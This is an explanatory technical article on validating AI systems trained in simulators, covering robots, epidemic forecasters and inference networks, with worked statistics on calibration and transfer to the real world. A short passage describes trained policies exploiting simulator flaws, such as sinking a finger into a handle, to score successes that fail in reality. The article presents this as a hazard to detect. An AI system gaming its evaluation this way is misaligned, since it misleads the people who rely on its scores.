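# Validating AI systems trained in simulation

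## What a system trained in simulation has to prove

A simulator is a program that produces artificial data or experience, such as a physics engine that moves a virtual robot arm, an epidemic model that generates daily case counts, or a language model that plays the part of a customer. Many AI systems now learn most or all of their skills in simulators and are then used with real robots, outbreaks and customers. Validating such a system means gathering evidence that what it learned in the simulator holds outside it. A high score on simulated cases is not enough, because those cases come from the simulator the system was trained in.

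Developers train systems in simulation mostly because real data are scarce. In *Reservoir*, which describes an open epidemic simulator, Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026) say that the real outbreak records available for training are several orders of magnitude smaller than the datasets behind recent progress in other fields. Their simulator has produced 500,000 artificial outbreaks covering a billion simulated days. Each comes with labels that no health agency could supply, such as the true number of infections and the effect of an intervention. In robotics, collecting real data takes robot time, operators and the work of resetting the scene after every attempt. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) notes in *Physical AI* that a simulator can also replay, on demand, situations too dangerous to stage with real hardware.

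One kind of system trained in simulation is a control policy, a learned rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. Developers train it in a physics engine, which can generate experience quickly. One humanoid project generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of human demonstration in 11 hours.

An amortised inference network estimates hidden quantities, called parameters, from measurements. Its developers draw parameter values from a prior (the probabilities they give those values before seeing data), simulate data from each draw, and train the network on the resulting pairs. The network then immediately returns a posterior, the updated probabilities, for any new dataset. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main methods.

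A forecaster takes in a history, such as weekly deaths, and returns predictions with intervals around them. *Mantis* (Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues, 2025) presents a disease forecaster of the same name that was trained on no real outbreaks. An emulator is a learned model that reproduces the output of a slower simulator, so that planners can compare many options in the time the simulator takes to run once. An emulator that matches its simulator perfectly also reproduces all of the simulator's errors.

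A table predictor trains on artificial tables and then predicts a column of a real one. Dudley and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* paper by Hollmann, Müller and colleagues as a successful example. A language-model agent practises with simulated users and tools. For example, an AI tutor may practise with simulated pupils.

### Performance in the simulator and in the world

Let S be a system's performance in the simulator and R its performance in the world, on whatever measure matters. Then

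R = S + (R − S).

This is true by arithmetic, and it helps sort evidence. An in-simulator test, which uses simulated cases held out of training, estimates S. The term in brackets reflects the simulation gap, the difference between what the simulator produces and what the world produces. Running more simulated cases makes the estimate of S more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the bracketed term.

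A system can perform worse than expected in the real world because it learned the simulator badly, because the simulator is wrong, or because training exploited the simulator's errors. Testing in the simulator can detect the first problem. For example, if a robot learned to open drawers with only a few handle heights and fumbles at the rest, S will be low when it is tested on held-out simulated drawers with other handle heights.

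Suppose the real drawers have a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks. *Physical AI* describes a version of this case in which the robot approaches and grips correctly, but then the pull stalls. When engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, the drawer opens easily. A million held-out simulated drawers would open too, since none of them has a damper. Epidemic simulators have the same problem. Reservoir leaves out risk-driven changes in behaviour, so a forecaster tested on held-out Reservoir outbreaks is never tested on a population that voluntarily stays at home as deaths rise.

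A policy can also exploit flaws in the simulator. Some physics engines let solid bodies overlap slightly, which keeps the calculation smooth. A policy that learns by trial and error may learn to sink a simulated finger a millimetre into a handle, which gives it a grip no real finger could get. The held-out test runs on the same engine, so it counts those pulls as successes.

Exploitation differs from ordinary simulator error because training selects for it. Let E = S − R be the amount by which the simulator overrates a system, where S is the system's score in simulation and R is its real performance. Training searches for a high S, which can come from a high R or a high E. An error that would average out to zero over randomly picked systems will therefore tend to be positive for the system that training picks. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) describes this for AI tutors, where artificial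 pupils with unrealistic misconceptions or learning speeds bias both the tutor's behaviour and its score. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) gives the same warning for recommender systems and adds that small errors in how a simulated user responds can compound over a long interaction.

Direct comparisons of S and R are mixed. In one robotics project that the *Physical AI* team reviews, a coding agent turned videos of robot workspaces into simulated scenes and developed control programs there. Out of 18 tasks, 10 succeeded in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also succeeded on the real arms. That is encouraging, but with only ten tasks, the 95% interval for the carry-over rate runs from about 44% to 97%. In an epidemic study, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), a mechanistic model (one that simulates infection and recovery from explicit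 equations) forecast better than a neural network in the synthetic scenarios but worse in the real one. Simulated scores would therefore have led to the wrong choice between the two for that outbreak. The paper suggests that the mechanistic model's stricter structure may hurt it when real data depart from the assumed dynamics.

### Verification, validation and calibration

Verification is checking that a program does what its makers intended, while validation is checking that it is adequate for a stated use. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026), which describes a pipeline that writes epidemic simulators automatically, separates the two. Its verification module checks that the code matches the intended flow diagram, that no group of people ever has a negative size, and that, deaths aside, the rates of change of all the groups sum to zero, so that nobody appears or vanishes.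 A simulator could pass all these checks and still describe a disease that does not exist. Validation is harder because it requires evidence from the real world. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argued that engineers can verify a program with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck.

Both questions apply separately to the simulator and to the system trained in it. Testing the system in the simulator is verification, because it checks that the network learned what its makers set out to teach it.

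"Calibration" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In the first, a modeller adjusts a simulator's parameters until its output matches measurements. With parameters ξ and real data D, the Bayesian form is

p(ξ | D) ∝ p(D | ξ) p(ξ),

where p(ξ) is the prior and p(D | ξ) is the probability of the data under those parameters. This works only as far as the simulator contains the right mechanisms. No friction coefficient turns a plain drawer into one with a damper. Statisticians call this misspecification: no setting of the parameters reproduces the real process. As more data arrive, Kelly and colleagues explain, standard Bayesian inference then concentrates on whichever setting is statistically closest to the truth. The posterior can thus become very confident about a value that describes nothing real.

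In the second meaning, a system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. The usual check is coverage, which is how often a stated interval contains the true value. Mantis's 95% intervals for early COVID-19 deaths contained the true value 91% of the time. A forecaster trained on a carefully fitted simulator can still be badly overconfident, so the terms "parameter fitting" and "coverage" are safer wherever a reader might confuse the two meanings.

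### Adequate for which claim?

Validation is relative to a context of use: the task, the conditions, and the decision for which someone means to trust the system. For example, the claim that a new drawer-opening robot ranks above its predecessor needs different evidence from the claim that it fails in fewer than 1 case in 100.

Suppose the simulator gives the new robot a success rate of 99.5% and the old one 95%, and overstates both by five points. The real rates are then 94.5% and 90%. The ranking claim is still true, but the failure-rate claim is far off, since the new robot fails 5.5% of the time instead of the predicted 0.5%. The ranking depends on the difference between the robots' values of E, so any error they share cancels out, whereas the failure rate depends on the new robot's E alone.

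*Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (2022) simulates 7 workplace vulnerabilities where a real site might have hundreds, so it presents its results as relative trends between safety policies and warns against relying on the numbers. Even relative trends assume that the error is shared. If the new robot trained longer in the simulator than the old one did, it had more opportunity to exploit the simulator, and its E may be larger. Similarly, the epidemic forecasters above swapped ranks because the move to real data hurt one more than the other.

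The failure-rate claim also requires a minimum number of real trials. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than 1 case in 100, it must complete 299 independent trials without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. If it fails once, the total rises to 473. The trials must be run on the drawers and in the offices where the robot will work.

### Can anyone prove a model true?

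Philosophers and earth scientists had a version of this argument decades ago, over groundwater and nuclear waste. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant establish as true, which is much stronger than the engineering sense above. Proof is possible in a closed system such as mathematics, where everything relevant to the conclusion is specified, but natural systems are open. Modellers know the inputs incompletely, lose fine-scale processes when they average over space, and rely on measurements that themselves depend on assumptions.

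If such a model disagrees with observation, something in it is wrong, though the modeller may be unable to say what. Agreement is even harder to interpret, because several different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel without anyone noticing. A true model would match the data, but concluding that a model is true because it matches the data is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. On this view, matching observations can confirm a model only partially and by degrees.

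The remarks by Oreskes and colleagues on tuning are the most relevant to AI. Some hydrologists fitted a model to one part of a record and then "verified" it on the other. The model typically did badly on the second part, so the modellers adjusted its parameters again, and the supposed test became more fitting. A review of five studies that later checked models' real predictions found that none of the models had accurately predicted the future. Oreskes and colleagues thought that many artificial intelligence models were also impossible to verify.

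Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, accepts most of this but argues that talk of "confirming the model" is also misguided, because modellers usually know from the outset that some of its assumptions are false. Such talk is also risky, because if a model is considered confirmed after matching one set of observations, people may trust outputs that do not deserve it. Parker proposes that evaluators test the narrower hypothesis that the model is very likely to achieve a given purpose in a given type of use, defined by the user, the method and the circumstances. One of Parker's examples is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use, in a climate like today's, to predict whether water at particular places will exceed a hazardous level within 48 hours.

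A claim that a model is adequate for particular uses can be tested and found false. Evaluators can try the model on a sample of those uses, and the strength of the evidence depends on how large and representative the sample is. Where direct testing is impossible, they must test the model under other conditions and give the results less weight to account for the differences. For example, success on flat ground gives only a little support to a model of how radioactive material would spread from a reactor among hills. Errors that cancel each other out are acceptable as long as they reliably do so in the circumstances the claim covers, so the claim should state those circumstances.

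Oreskes and colleagues had already noted that if a model's purpose is to comply with a regulation, calling it "adequate for purpose" leaves open whether the regulation is adequate. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can stop working as a standard when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use it. Wallis's case comes from microbiome research, but a public simulator is in much the same position, because its makers cannot foresee every system that others will train on it. Neither objection implies that a model can be proved true, but they show that somebody has to choose the purpose and defend the choice, and that with a shared simulator this job falls to whoever deploys the trained system. A simulator may also be adequate for one purpose and not for another. For example, a simulator with a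 crude friction model, varied widely during training, might produce a robust policy and still give a useless estimate of how often that policy fails.

### Real data in simulation-only pipelines

Testing a system in its context of use requires real data that played no part in building it. Systems described as "trained only in simulation" or "zero-shot" have often been built using some real data, which cannot then be used for this test.

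The simplest case is parameter fitting. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022), a survey, describes a forecaster whose inputs included synthetic data from an epidemic model already fitted to real data. Any record used in that fitting influenced the forecaster, even if the record was never a direct input.

Real data also enter through the choice of ranges, where they are harder to spot. Reservoir draws each simulated disease's infectious period from a distribution with a median of five days, and about 90% of the draws fall between 2 and 11 days. Dudley and colleagues support that choice with a study of how long people with COVID-19 stay infectious and another on pneumonic plague. They also cite estimates from COVID-19 and influenza for their range of how fast a disease spreads from person to person. Training on these draws involves no COVID-19 case counts, but the network's makers knew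 roughly how COVID-19 behaves. A forecaster in February 2020 did not, so the network has an advantage in any test on the early pandemic, including Mantis's. The advantage is probably small, because the ranges are wide enough to cover many diseases.

The last entry point is the choice of the final checkpoint from the many versions of a network saved during training. *TDEFSI* (2020), an epidemic forecaster, used simulated validation curves to make this choice, so it used no real data at that step. If a team instead tests ten checkpoints on a real robot, 20 trials each, and keeps the best, the winning score will tend to overstate how well that checkpoint works, even though the trials are real. For example, if every checkpoint truly succeeds 80% of the time, the winner will score about 93% on average.

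*Physical AI* sets the rule that evidence used for fitting or selection cannot also serve as an independent check. To follow it, a team has to record which decisions each real dataset informed. In the drawer case, the engineers measure the damper with a force-sensing gripper, add it to the simulator and retrain the policy. The drawers they measured no longer count as unseen, so they test the new policy on other drawers, some at the same site and some elsewhere.

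## Checking the simulator against the world

In the drawer example, the engineers learned about the damper because the robot stalled. They would have found it sooner by pulling a few real drawers with a force gauge. Checks like this compare the simulator with the world before any system trains in it. Modellers first test each component alone, then the whole simulator against records that nobody used to tune it, and then the part that imitates how people measure and report data. Finally, they check whether the simulated cases cover the range found in reality.

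### Components

A component test isolates one mechanism and compares it with a measurement or a more detailed model. Climate models need such tests for low clouds, which are much smaller than a model's grid cells and are therefore represented by a simplified formula with adjustable parameters. *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility* describes how modellers tune this formula for two French climate models. They run a single vertical column of the model and compare it with a three-dimensional, high-resolution simulation of the same clouds. They use the detailed simulation because observations are hard to collect at that scale, but the test cannot reveal an error that both simulations share.

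Simulators of legged robots have often modeled the motors inaccurately. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a 2019 project in which Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the simulator's motor equations with a learned network. Policies trained in the corrected simulator worked on the real four-legged robot without further training, and could get it back up after a fall.

Component tests come first because they can expose errors that cancel in the whole, the problem Oreskes and colleagues warned about.

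### Hindcasts and tuning

A hindcast runs the simulator over a past period and compares the output with what happened. It is a weaker test if the modellers adjusted the simulator to match data from that period.

Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, give an unusually frank account of tuning a climate model to match observed warming. After their group fixed several programming errors, the model's climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, roughly doubled to about 7°C. The previous version, at 3.5°C, already warmed more than the real twentieth century did. The group therefore set a target of about 3°C and reached 2.8°C, mostly by changing how strongly shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air. On average, a hundred runs of the tuned model tracked the observed warming very well. Mauritsen and Roeckner point out that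 this match is not a purely empirical result, since the modellers knew the observed warming in advance.

*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 23 modelling centres, in which 35% treated twentieth-century warming as an important development target and 30% would not consider it at all. Even for the 30%, that warming may not be an independent test of the model. *Uncertainty in the response of terrestrial carbon sink to environmental drivers* argues that knowing the usual benchmark invariably influences modellers' decisions.

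Some philosophers reject the rule against using the same data to tune a model and to confirm it. *Climate models, calibration, and confirmation* argues that the practice is entirely proper on a Bayesian account, because evidence favours one model over another to the extent that the first makes the evidence more probable, regardless of when the modeller saw the data. Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher’s Look at Model-Tuning*, replies that under certain conditions a successful prediction does confirm a model more than a tuned fit. Someone validating a simulator can leave this dispute open, because they need to know how large its errors will be on new cases, and its errors on the data it was tuned to will usually be smaller.

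A record used to tune a model can still test it on features that nobody tuned it to match. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a simple two-layer climate model to see what would have happened if they had kept the 7°C sensitivity and offset it with stronger cooling from air pollution. The total warming again came out about right, but the simulated decades from the 1960s to the early 2000s were too cold. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for climate models, uses the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which briefly disturbed the climate, as another such test. It warns that a model trained on historical data may reproduce the eruption's effects by overfitting. As a partial guard, it requires the changes in radiation and temperature to vary together correctly.

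### Parameter sets that fit equally well

Different parameter values can fit the past equally well and then give different futures. In the simplest epidemic model, each infectious person infects β others per day at the start, and infectious people recover at rate γ per day. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infectious people I follows

dI/dt = (β − γ)I, so I(t) = I(0)eʳᵗ with r = β − γ.

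We can therefore estimate the difference between β and γ from early case counts, but not either value separately. R0, the average number of people one case infects in a population without immunity, depends on their ratio, β/γ. Cases of both diseases below initially double every three and a half days.

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| γ | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Early growth rate r, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
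| Average infectious period | 3.3 days | 10 days |
| R0 | 1.67 | 3 |
| Share eventually infected if nothing changes | 68% | 94% |
| Growth rate if contacts halve at the start | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Two epidemics can have the same early case counts but respond differently to closures. Halving contacts might end one and only slow the other. A modeller who fits a single parameter set to the early counts and trains a policy adviser on it could therefore build in the wrong advice about closures. Collecting more early counts would not help, but the modeller could test one component of the simulator separately by following individual patients to see how long they stay infectious. This gives the recovery rate, γ, and the epidemic's growth rate then gives the transmission rate, β. Until someone has done that, the training data should include both diseases.

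Climate models have the same ambiguity. Golaz, Horowitz and Levy note in *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model* that several combinations of cloud parameters produce the same balance between incoming and outgoing radiation. Yet each modelling centre usually contributes only one or two configurations to the comparisons behind international climate reports, according to *Toward machine-assisted tuning avoiding the underestimation of uncertainty in climate change projections* (Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues, 2023). That paper uses machine learning to select other configurations and finds different "warming worlds", all consistent with present-day observations. An emulator trained on one configuration would give no sign that the others exist.

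### The observation model

Health agencies see reported cases, which differ from infections. An epidemic simulator therefore needs an observation model, which turns true events into the records an agency would receive. In Reservoir, the outbreak simulator introduced earlier, Dudley and colleagues first add random noise to the true daily infections y. The noisy count has mean y and variance y + y²/k, where k is drawn once per outbreak, with a median of 50. On a day with 1,000 infections, the standard deviation at k = 50 is about 145, compared with 32 if cases were counted independently at random. The simulator can then add under-reporting that lessens over time, weekday effects, laboratory errors that affect whole batches of tests, and reporting delays, each switched on or off independently for each outbreak.

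Errors in modelling how cases are reported can look like errors in the disease model. Suppose infections are flat while the share that gets reported rises from 10% to 40% over four weeks. Reported cases quadruple, and a modeller who assumes constant reporting will infer that infections are growing by about 5% a day. Modellers can check the reporting model separately by comparing its weekday patterns and delays with those in an agency's records, and by using antibody surveys to estimate how many infections went unreported. Similarly, robot developers can compare the simulated camera's noise and delay with the real camera's.

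### The spread of simulated cases

The last check is whether reality falls within the simulator's range. Mauritsen and Roeckner found that the observed temperature only occasionally left the range of their hundred runs, as expected if the average response is right and the simulated natural variability is realistic. Frequent departures would have meant a biased model or too little simulated variability. But all the runs used the same parameters, so their spread did not include uncertainty about the parameters.

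A generator of training data needs a much wider range, because it has to cover diseases nobody has seen yet. For each outbreak, Reservoir first draws a structure, which determines, for example, whether there is a delay between infection and infectiousness and whether immunity lasts. It then draws the disease's parameters, a population of between 5,000 and 40 million, and, for a quarter of outbreaks, interventions. Finally, it simulates infections and recoveries as random events and applies the observation model.

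Reservoir then discards outbreaks that die out at once and draws replacements. It keeps a run only if the run produces at least ten infections, or five for a disease already established in the population. The resulting dataset doesn't follow the declared prior p(θ), where θ stands for all the drawn parameters. It follows

p(θ | kept) ∝ p(θ) × P(kept | θ).

Dudley and colleagues disclose this and note that the rule mostly removes draws with R0 near one, few initial infections or short infectious periods. The effect can be large when an outbreak starts from a single case. In the simplest random model, one case leads to at least ten more infections 26% of the time if R0 is 1.2, and 67% of the time if R0 is 3. If the generator drew both values equally often, the kept set would contain more than twice as many outbreaks with an R0 of 3 as with an R0 of 1.2. Across the whole dataset the distortion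 is probably much smaller, because runs start with up to 50 infections and most also receive imported cases.

Whether the distortion matters depends on how the forecaster will be used. A forecaster that health agencies use only after an outbreak has taken off should learn from outbreaks that took off. But one that must predict whether two cases will become an epidemic would learn from this dataset to overestimate the chance. Reservoir stores the parameters of every kept run, so users can plot the training set's parameters and compare them with those of real diseases. They can also lower the threshold.

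### Domain randomisation

Roboticists deliberately widen the spread with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training. The team sets a range for each quantity it is unsure of, and the program draws a value from each range before every simulated attempt. The policy is trained to do well on average over the draws, so it has to learn behaviour that works across the ranges. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains a mobile robot for kitchen work, turns the camera by up to 5 degrees either way, draws sliding friction between 0.5 and 1.0, and varies the strength of the motor controller by about 10%.

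The aim, as Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, put it formally, is

supp(p_real) ⊆ supp(p_DR),

which means that every observation possible in the real world is also possible somewhere in the randomised simulator. They trained policies for five tasks on simulated demonstrations and ran more than 10,000 real trials. The randomised settings were the background, the lighting, the clutter on the table, the camera position and the table height. The simulated tests used variations that the policies had not met in training.

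| Task | Real success, nothing randomised | Real success, all five randomised | Simulated success, all five randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a bell | 2.7% | 49.7% | 54% |
| Place an empty cup | 5.4% | 41.0% | 44% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 0.0% | 11.5% | 49% |
| Stack two bowls | 26.2% | 63.1% | 65% |
| Place two bottles | 1.5% | 23.8% | 52% |

The average success rate in the real world rose from 7% to 38%. Randomising table height alone raised it to 27%, compared with 13% for lighting alone, so geometry mattered more than appearance.

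The hammer result is the most useful for validation. In simulation, the hammer task looked about as easy as the bell task, but the real robot succeeded at it less than a quarter as often. None of the five randomised settings changed weight, friction or contact, which matter more for swinging a hammer than for pressing a bell. That may explain the difference, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

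Varying a simulator parameter over a wide range can cover an unknown value, but it cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. Varying friction produces loose drawers and stiff drawers, but never one with a damper, which resists more the faster the robot pulls. He and Xu describe a real case from 2018 in which Tan and colleagues found that randomising the dynamics of a four-legged robot was not enough, and had to improve the motor model first and then randomise only the remaining uncertainty.

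Developers can partly work around this limit. Some teams train against random or adversarial forces, which can prepare a policy for a mechanism the simulator lacks if its effect resembles a push. Reservoir randomises the structure of the disease model as well as its parameters, but only among structures that someone has programmed. None of these structures limits the number of hospital beds, for example, so no setting produces an outbreak in which deaths rise because the wards are full.

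Training on wide ranges can also reduce performance when conditions stay fixed. In a simulated screw-grasping task in *ARSTAG* (2026), a policy trained without varied backgrounds succeeded 87.5% of the time when the background stayed fixed, compared with 72.5% for a policy trained with them. When the background varied, the first policy never succeeded and the second succeeded 77.5% of the time. *AffordSim* (2026) tested how wide a range should be, using real trials in which objects appeared within a 10 cm window. The best policy succeeded in 3 of 10 trials after training on a 10 cm window, 5 of 10 after 20 cm and 4 of 10 after 30 cm. Some extra width seems to help, but ten trials per setting are too few to identify the best width, and training on the wider windows also used more data.

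### Simulation-gap functions

Domain randomisation leaves the simulation gap unmeasured. A simulation-gap function instead puts an upper limit on the simulator's error over one time step, for every state and command in a stated range. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, start with a simple model f and a more realistic system f̂. Each takes a state x, such as a robot's position, and a command u, and returns the next state. They look for a function γ such that, for each state variable,

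|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u) for all x and u in the range.

To find it, they choose a grid of states and commands, run both systems for one step from every grid point, and record the differences. They then train a neural network whose output is as low as possible while staying above every recorded difference.

Between grid points there are no data, so the method assumes smoothness. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if moving a distance d changes its value by at most L × d. Let every state lie within ε₁ of a grid state, and every command within ε₂ of a grid command. If the true gap has constants L₁ for states and L₂ for commands, and the network g has constant L₃, then

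|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ g(x, u) + L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + L₃√(ε₁² + ε₂²).

The extra terms cover the largest amount the gap and the network could change between a grid point and its surroundings. Engineers can then design a controller that tolerates any error up to this bound at every step. In the study's first example, a controller designed for the simple model alone drove a wheeled robot into an obstacle in the realistic system, while one designed using the bound reached its target.

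The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the smoothness constants, which the method estimates from a finite sample. It can also be loose. With the values reported for the wheeled robot, the extra terms add about 0.20 to the network's own limit of 0.11 for the first coordinate, and the total is about as large as the 0.3 units the robot can travel along that axis in one step. A finer grid tightens the bound, but the number of runs grows quickly. Halving the spacing multiplies it by 16 for this robot, which has two position variables and two commands, and by about two million for a seven-joint arm with 21 variables. Contact is harder still, because the force on a finger can jump when it touches a handle, and a function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant.

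The main weakness is that Sangeerth and Jagtap used Gazebo and PyBullet, two widely used robot simulators, for f̂ instead of a real robot. Their bound therefore covers only the difference between two programs, and if both lack the damper, the bound will not include its effect.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extended the method to systems with random noise. A controller built on an earlier bound that ignored noise collided in 44 of 1,000 noisy runs, while the new one collided in none of 1,000. The new controller's formal guarantee holds with about 96% confidence but covers only the average path, which can clear an obstacle that individual runs hit. The paper again used Gazebo and PyBullet in place of the real world and leaves measuring the gap with real data to future work. That would mean putting a physical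 robot into each state on the grid, issuing each command and recording the result. The method for noisy systems repeated each such step 1,000 times in simulation.

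## Checking that the system learned the simulator correctly

A network can learn even a good simulator badly. Its developers may have stopped training too early, simulated too few cases, or chosen a network too simple to represent the posteriors. They can look for these faults with simulated cases, because they know the true answer to each one.

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced a check for any program that returns samples from a posterior. A single test case would reveal little, since even a perfect 90% interval misses the truth one time in ten. Simulation-based calibration therefore uses many:

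1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with θ* to produce data y.
3. Give y to the network and draw L samples from the posterior it returns.
4. Count the samples that are smaller than θ*. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat N times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the network's posteriors are right, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat, apart from chance variation. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, says reliable results typically take 1,000 to 10,000 simulations. An amortised network can process that many in seconds.

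Here is a case simple enough to solve by hand. Write N(m, v) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. A quantity θ has the prior N(0, 1), and an instrument measures it with noise:

y = θ + ε, where ε ~ N(0, 1).

The measurement and the prior are equally precise, so the exact posterior is N(y/2, 1/2), with its mean halfway between y and the prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.71. With L = 99 there are 100 possible ranks, which fit into 20 bins of five. Over 1,000 repeats, each bin should hold about 50 ranks if the network is correct. Talts and colleagues draw a band around the expected count that should contain 99% of the bins, here from about 33 to 69.

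### Why the ranks are uniform

The procedure chooses θ* first and then y. Choosing y first, from the overall distribution of simulated data, and then θ* from the exact posterior for that y would produce the same mix of pairs, because

p(θ) p(y | θ) = p(y) p(θ | y).

For any given y, then, θ* is a draw from the exact posterior. If the network's posterior is also exact, θ* and the L samples are L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so θ* is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest.

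The algebra agrees. Let u be the posterior probability of a value below θ*. Since θ* comes from that posterior, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Each sample falls below θ* with probability u, so the rank follows a binomial distribution for any fixed u. Averaging over u gives

P(rank = r) = ∫₀¹ C(L, r) uʳ (1 − u)ᴸ⁻ʳ du = 1/(L + 1),

where C(L, r) is the number of ways to choose r samples out of L.

### Reading the histogram

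Suppose the network returns the right mean but half the right standard deviation. Measured in reported standard deviations, the true value is then twice as far from the mean as it should be. It falls below the network's 5% point whenever a standard normal variable is below −1.645/2 = −0.82, which has probability 0.205. About 205 ranks therefore land in each end bin, and the histogram is U-shaped.

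| Network's posterior | Shape | Lowest bin | Each of the two middle bins | Highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Flat | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half the right standard deviation | U | 205 | 25 | 205 |
| Twice the right standard deviation | Hump | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| Mean too high by half a standard deviation | Downward slope | 126 | 44 | 16 |

(These counts ignore the error from using only 99 samples, which changes them by a few ranks at most.)

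The direction of a slope in the rank histogram is easy to get backwards. A network whose estimates are too high produces too many low ranks, because most of its samples lie above the true value.

In *Validating Uncertainty Propagation Approaches for Two-Stage Bayesian Spatial Models Using Simulation-Based Calibration*, Villejo, Martino and colleagues (2025) used the method to check a common shortcut in disease mapping. Analysts first estimate something like humidity across a region, then relate it to case counts as if the estimate were exact. They found that this shortcut understates the uncertainty in the second step, while repeating that step over many plausible humidity maps captures the uncertainty correctly.

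### A correct network in a different world

Now suppose the network has learned the simulator perfectly, but the real instrument reads two units too high:

y = θ + 2 + ε.

The calibration test still produces a flat histogram, because every y in it comes from the simulator, which has no offset. Given a real measurement, the network goes on returning N(y/2, 1/2). The gap between the true value and the reported mean is

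θ − y/2 = θ − (θ + 2 + ε)/2 = (θ − ε)/2 − 1.

If real values of θ follow the prior, (θ − ε)/2 has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. The gap is therefore distributed as N(−1, 1/2), when the network assumes N(0, 1/2). The network's 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.707 = 1.163 on either side of its mean, so its real coverage is

P(−1.163 < θ − y/2 < 1.163) = Φ(2.163/0.707) − Φ(−0.163/0.707) = Φ(3.06) − Φ(−0.23) ≈ 0.59,

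where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The interval contains the truth in only about 59% of real cases, and in almost all the others the truth lies below it.

By coincidence, the network with half the right standard deviation also has 59% coverage, even in the simulator. The histogram exposes its narrow posteriors but not the offset. Real measurements that average 2 instead of 0 might reveal the offset, as the next section explains. Talts and colleagues acknowledge that their method checks only the computation and that checking the model's assumptions takes other tests.

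### A network that ignores the data

The rank test can also miss failures inside the simulator. If training fails completely, the network might return the prior, N(0, 1), whatever the measurement. The true value and the 99 samples are then all independent draws from N(0, 1), so the histogram is flat. The 90% intervals also contain the truth 90% of the time, although they are 3.29 units wide when 2.33 would be enough.

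*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) explains that such a network passes because its errors cancel. When y is positive, θ* and its rank both tend to be high. In the normal example, about 500 of the 1,000 repeats have a positive y. About 49 of their ranks fall in the top bin and one or two in the bottom bin, compared with the expected 25 in each. The repeats with a negative y show the reverse pattern, so the combined ranks are spread evenly across the bins.

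The remedy is to rank a test quantity that depends on both the data and θ. For instance, a developer could rank θ when y is positive and −θ when y is negative. Both slopes then point the same way, and the top bin holds about 97 of the 1,000 ranks and the bottom bin about three.

Modrák and colleagues recommend the likelihood, p(y | θ), as a general choice. It measures how well a parameter value explains the data, and values drawn from the prior usually explain y worse than θ* does. In the normal example, an average of 69 of the 99 samples from the prior have a lower likelihood than θ*, compared with 49.5 for a correct network. Using the likelihood in a similar model with two parameters, Modrák and colleagues detected a posterior equal to the prior within a handful of simulations. They also detected a posterior that was right for each parameter separately but wrong about how the two vary together.

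For any wrong posterior, some data-dependent quantity will provably produce uneven ranks. But finding the quantity used in the proof requires knowing the correct posterior, so developers have to guess which quantities to try. Small errors can also stay hidden. When a program ignored one data point out of 20, the likelihood of the whole dataset showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, while the likelihood of the ignored point revealed the error fairly quickly.

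Many simulators can produce data but cannot calculate a likelihood, which is a main reason for training an inference network. Their users can still use quantities like the sign-flipped θ above, and they can also measure how much the network learns from the data. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) recommends supplementing coverage with the expected information gain, the average of log p̂(θ* | y) − log p(θ*), where p̂ is the network's posterior. This average is zero for a network that returns the prior and ½ log 2, or about 0.35, for the exact posterior in the normal example.

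### Testing all parameters together

Networks often infer many parameters at once, and checking a separate histogram for each can miss errors in the relationships between them. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, proposed a joint test called Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP). For each simulated case, the tester picks a random reference point in the parameter space and records the share of posterior samples that lie closer to it than the true parameters do. If the posterior is right, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across cases, for the same reason that ranks are.
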